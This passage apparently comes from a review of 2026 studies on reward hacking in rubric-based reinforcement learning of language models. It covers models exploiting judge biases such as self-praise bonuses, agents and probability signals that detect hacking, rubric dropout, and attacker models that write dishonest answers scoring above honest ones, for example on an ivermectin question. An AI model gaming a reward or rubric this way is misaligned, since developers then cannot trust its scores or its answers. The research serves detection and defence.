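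*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of the problem to adding up scores for separate criteria. If ten criteria count equally, a medical answer that omits the advice to call an ambulance but meets the other nine scores 0.9. If that advice is instead in a group of five criteria that earn credit only when all five are met, the same answer scores 0.5. Grouping criteria this way falls between per-constraint and all-or-nothing scoring.

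In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician criteria, which cover whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same criteria, without rewording them, recovered a third of the loss. The paper's full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physician criteria, still far below the untrained model. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, so a length limit alone would not have solved the problem.

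The damage may not extend to every kind of request. Judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in dialogue and almost always preferred it in writing. Both are closer to ordinary instruction following than medicine is. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and another in 90%, so grading without a rubric can also be unreliable.

### Adding a known bias to the judge

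*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence, using instruction-following data. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, the dataset built for VerIF. One judge graded each response against the rubric, and another added 0.5 to the reward if it found a chosen feature in the response. The researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see when the model began optimizing for the bonus instead of the task.

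| Training on VerInstruct | Start of hacking | Ai2's IFBench, strict |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.7% |
| No added bias | – | 33.3% |
| Bonus for certain words | Step 116 | 27.3% |
| Bonus for a certain format | Step 301 | 27.3% |
| Bonus for self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7% |

IFBench has about 300 prompts, so only the drop after the self-praise bonus is clearly too large to be chance. A fourth bias, towards phrases of blessing, produced no hacking on this dataset. Models exploited a feature sooner when it already tended to appear in good responses, presumably because ordinary training reinforced it too.

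Developers may be able to predict which flaw a model will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) ran experiments with judges of maths answers. They multiplied how often a model produced a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest product.

### Detecting it during training

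Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus, and it compares early responses with late ones. The better of two versions found hacking in all six test runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Two monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of them. All six runs contained hacking, so this test doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

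The Scale AI study offers a signal that needs no outside judge. The researchers put the rubric in the model's prompt and sample ten responses. They then calculate how probable the same model finds each response with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The difference, averaged per token, is the "self-internalization gap":

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

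Here *x* is the question, *C* the rubric, and *y* a response written with access to the rubric. The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training, too late for a developer to use it to decide when to stop.

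### Rubric dropout

Hiding part of the rubric at each training step makes it harder for a model to rely on one easy criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. All responses to a prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those responses with one another.

The method doesn't change which responses have an advantage on average, but it makes some advantages noisier. If *f* is the share of criteria removed and *u* is a response's lead over its group's average before scaling, then

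$$\mathbb{E}[u]=(1-f)\,u_{\text{full}}\qquad\qquad \operatorname{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

where *d* is the part of the lead that comes from criterion *k*. A three-point lead from one criterion has three times the variance of a lead made up of one point from each of three criteria. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why dropout might discourage narrow tricks, not as an established explanation.

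GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models on other benchmarks. These are its average scores late in training:

| Model | Field | No dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
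| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Without dropout, the 8B science model reached 67.5 around step 200, so stopping there would have worked better than continuing with dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. A rival method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

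Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because one can keep rewarding a trick when the other is dropped. If two duplicates are each dropped independently half the time, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further in both fields. But no form of dropout can penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Attacking the rubric before training

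Model-written rubrics commonly have gaps. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven rubric writers on 150 questions that could not be answered from the supplied evidence. An attacking model tailored a response to each rubric, and on 8% to 26% of the questions a dishonest response scored at least as high as an honest one.

One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. The rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. The attacker's answer scored 100 and the honest one 36. The measured rates depend heavily on who judges dishonesty. On a harder set of 45 questions, changing only that final check moved one writer's rate from 33% to 76%.

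RubricArmor uses such attacks to repair a rubric before any training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a loop of up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes a response that should pass every criterion despite a serious flaw.
2. A judge confirms that it earns full marks, and another model confirms the flaw.
3. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands if the response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

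In the paper's example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the capital's name, so the response gets full marks until the repair adds the missing check.

Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. The number of criteria hardly grew, so longer lists do not explain the improvement. The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 ordinary user requests, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures.

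RubricArmor led on every measure that corrects for length or style, though some of its leads were small. It raised Qwen3-4B's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.0 to 42.4, while a simpler checklist method reached 42.2. The leads suggest that RubricArmor's models were not merely writing longer or more heavily formatted answers, and the paper treats them as indirect evidence of less reward hacking.
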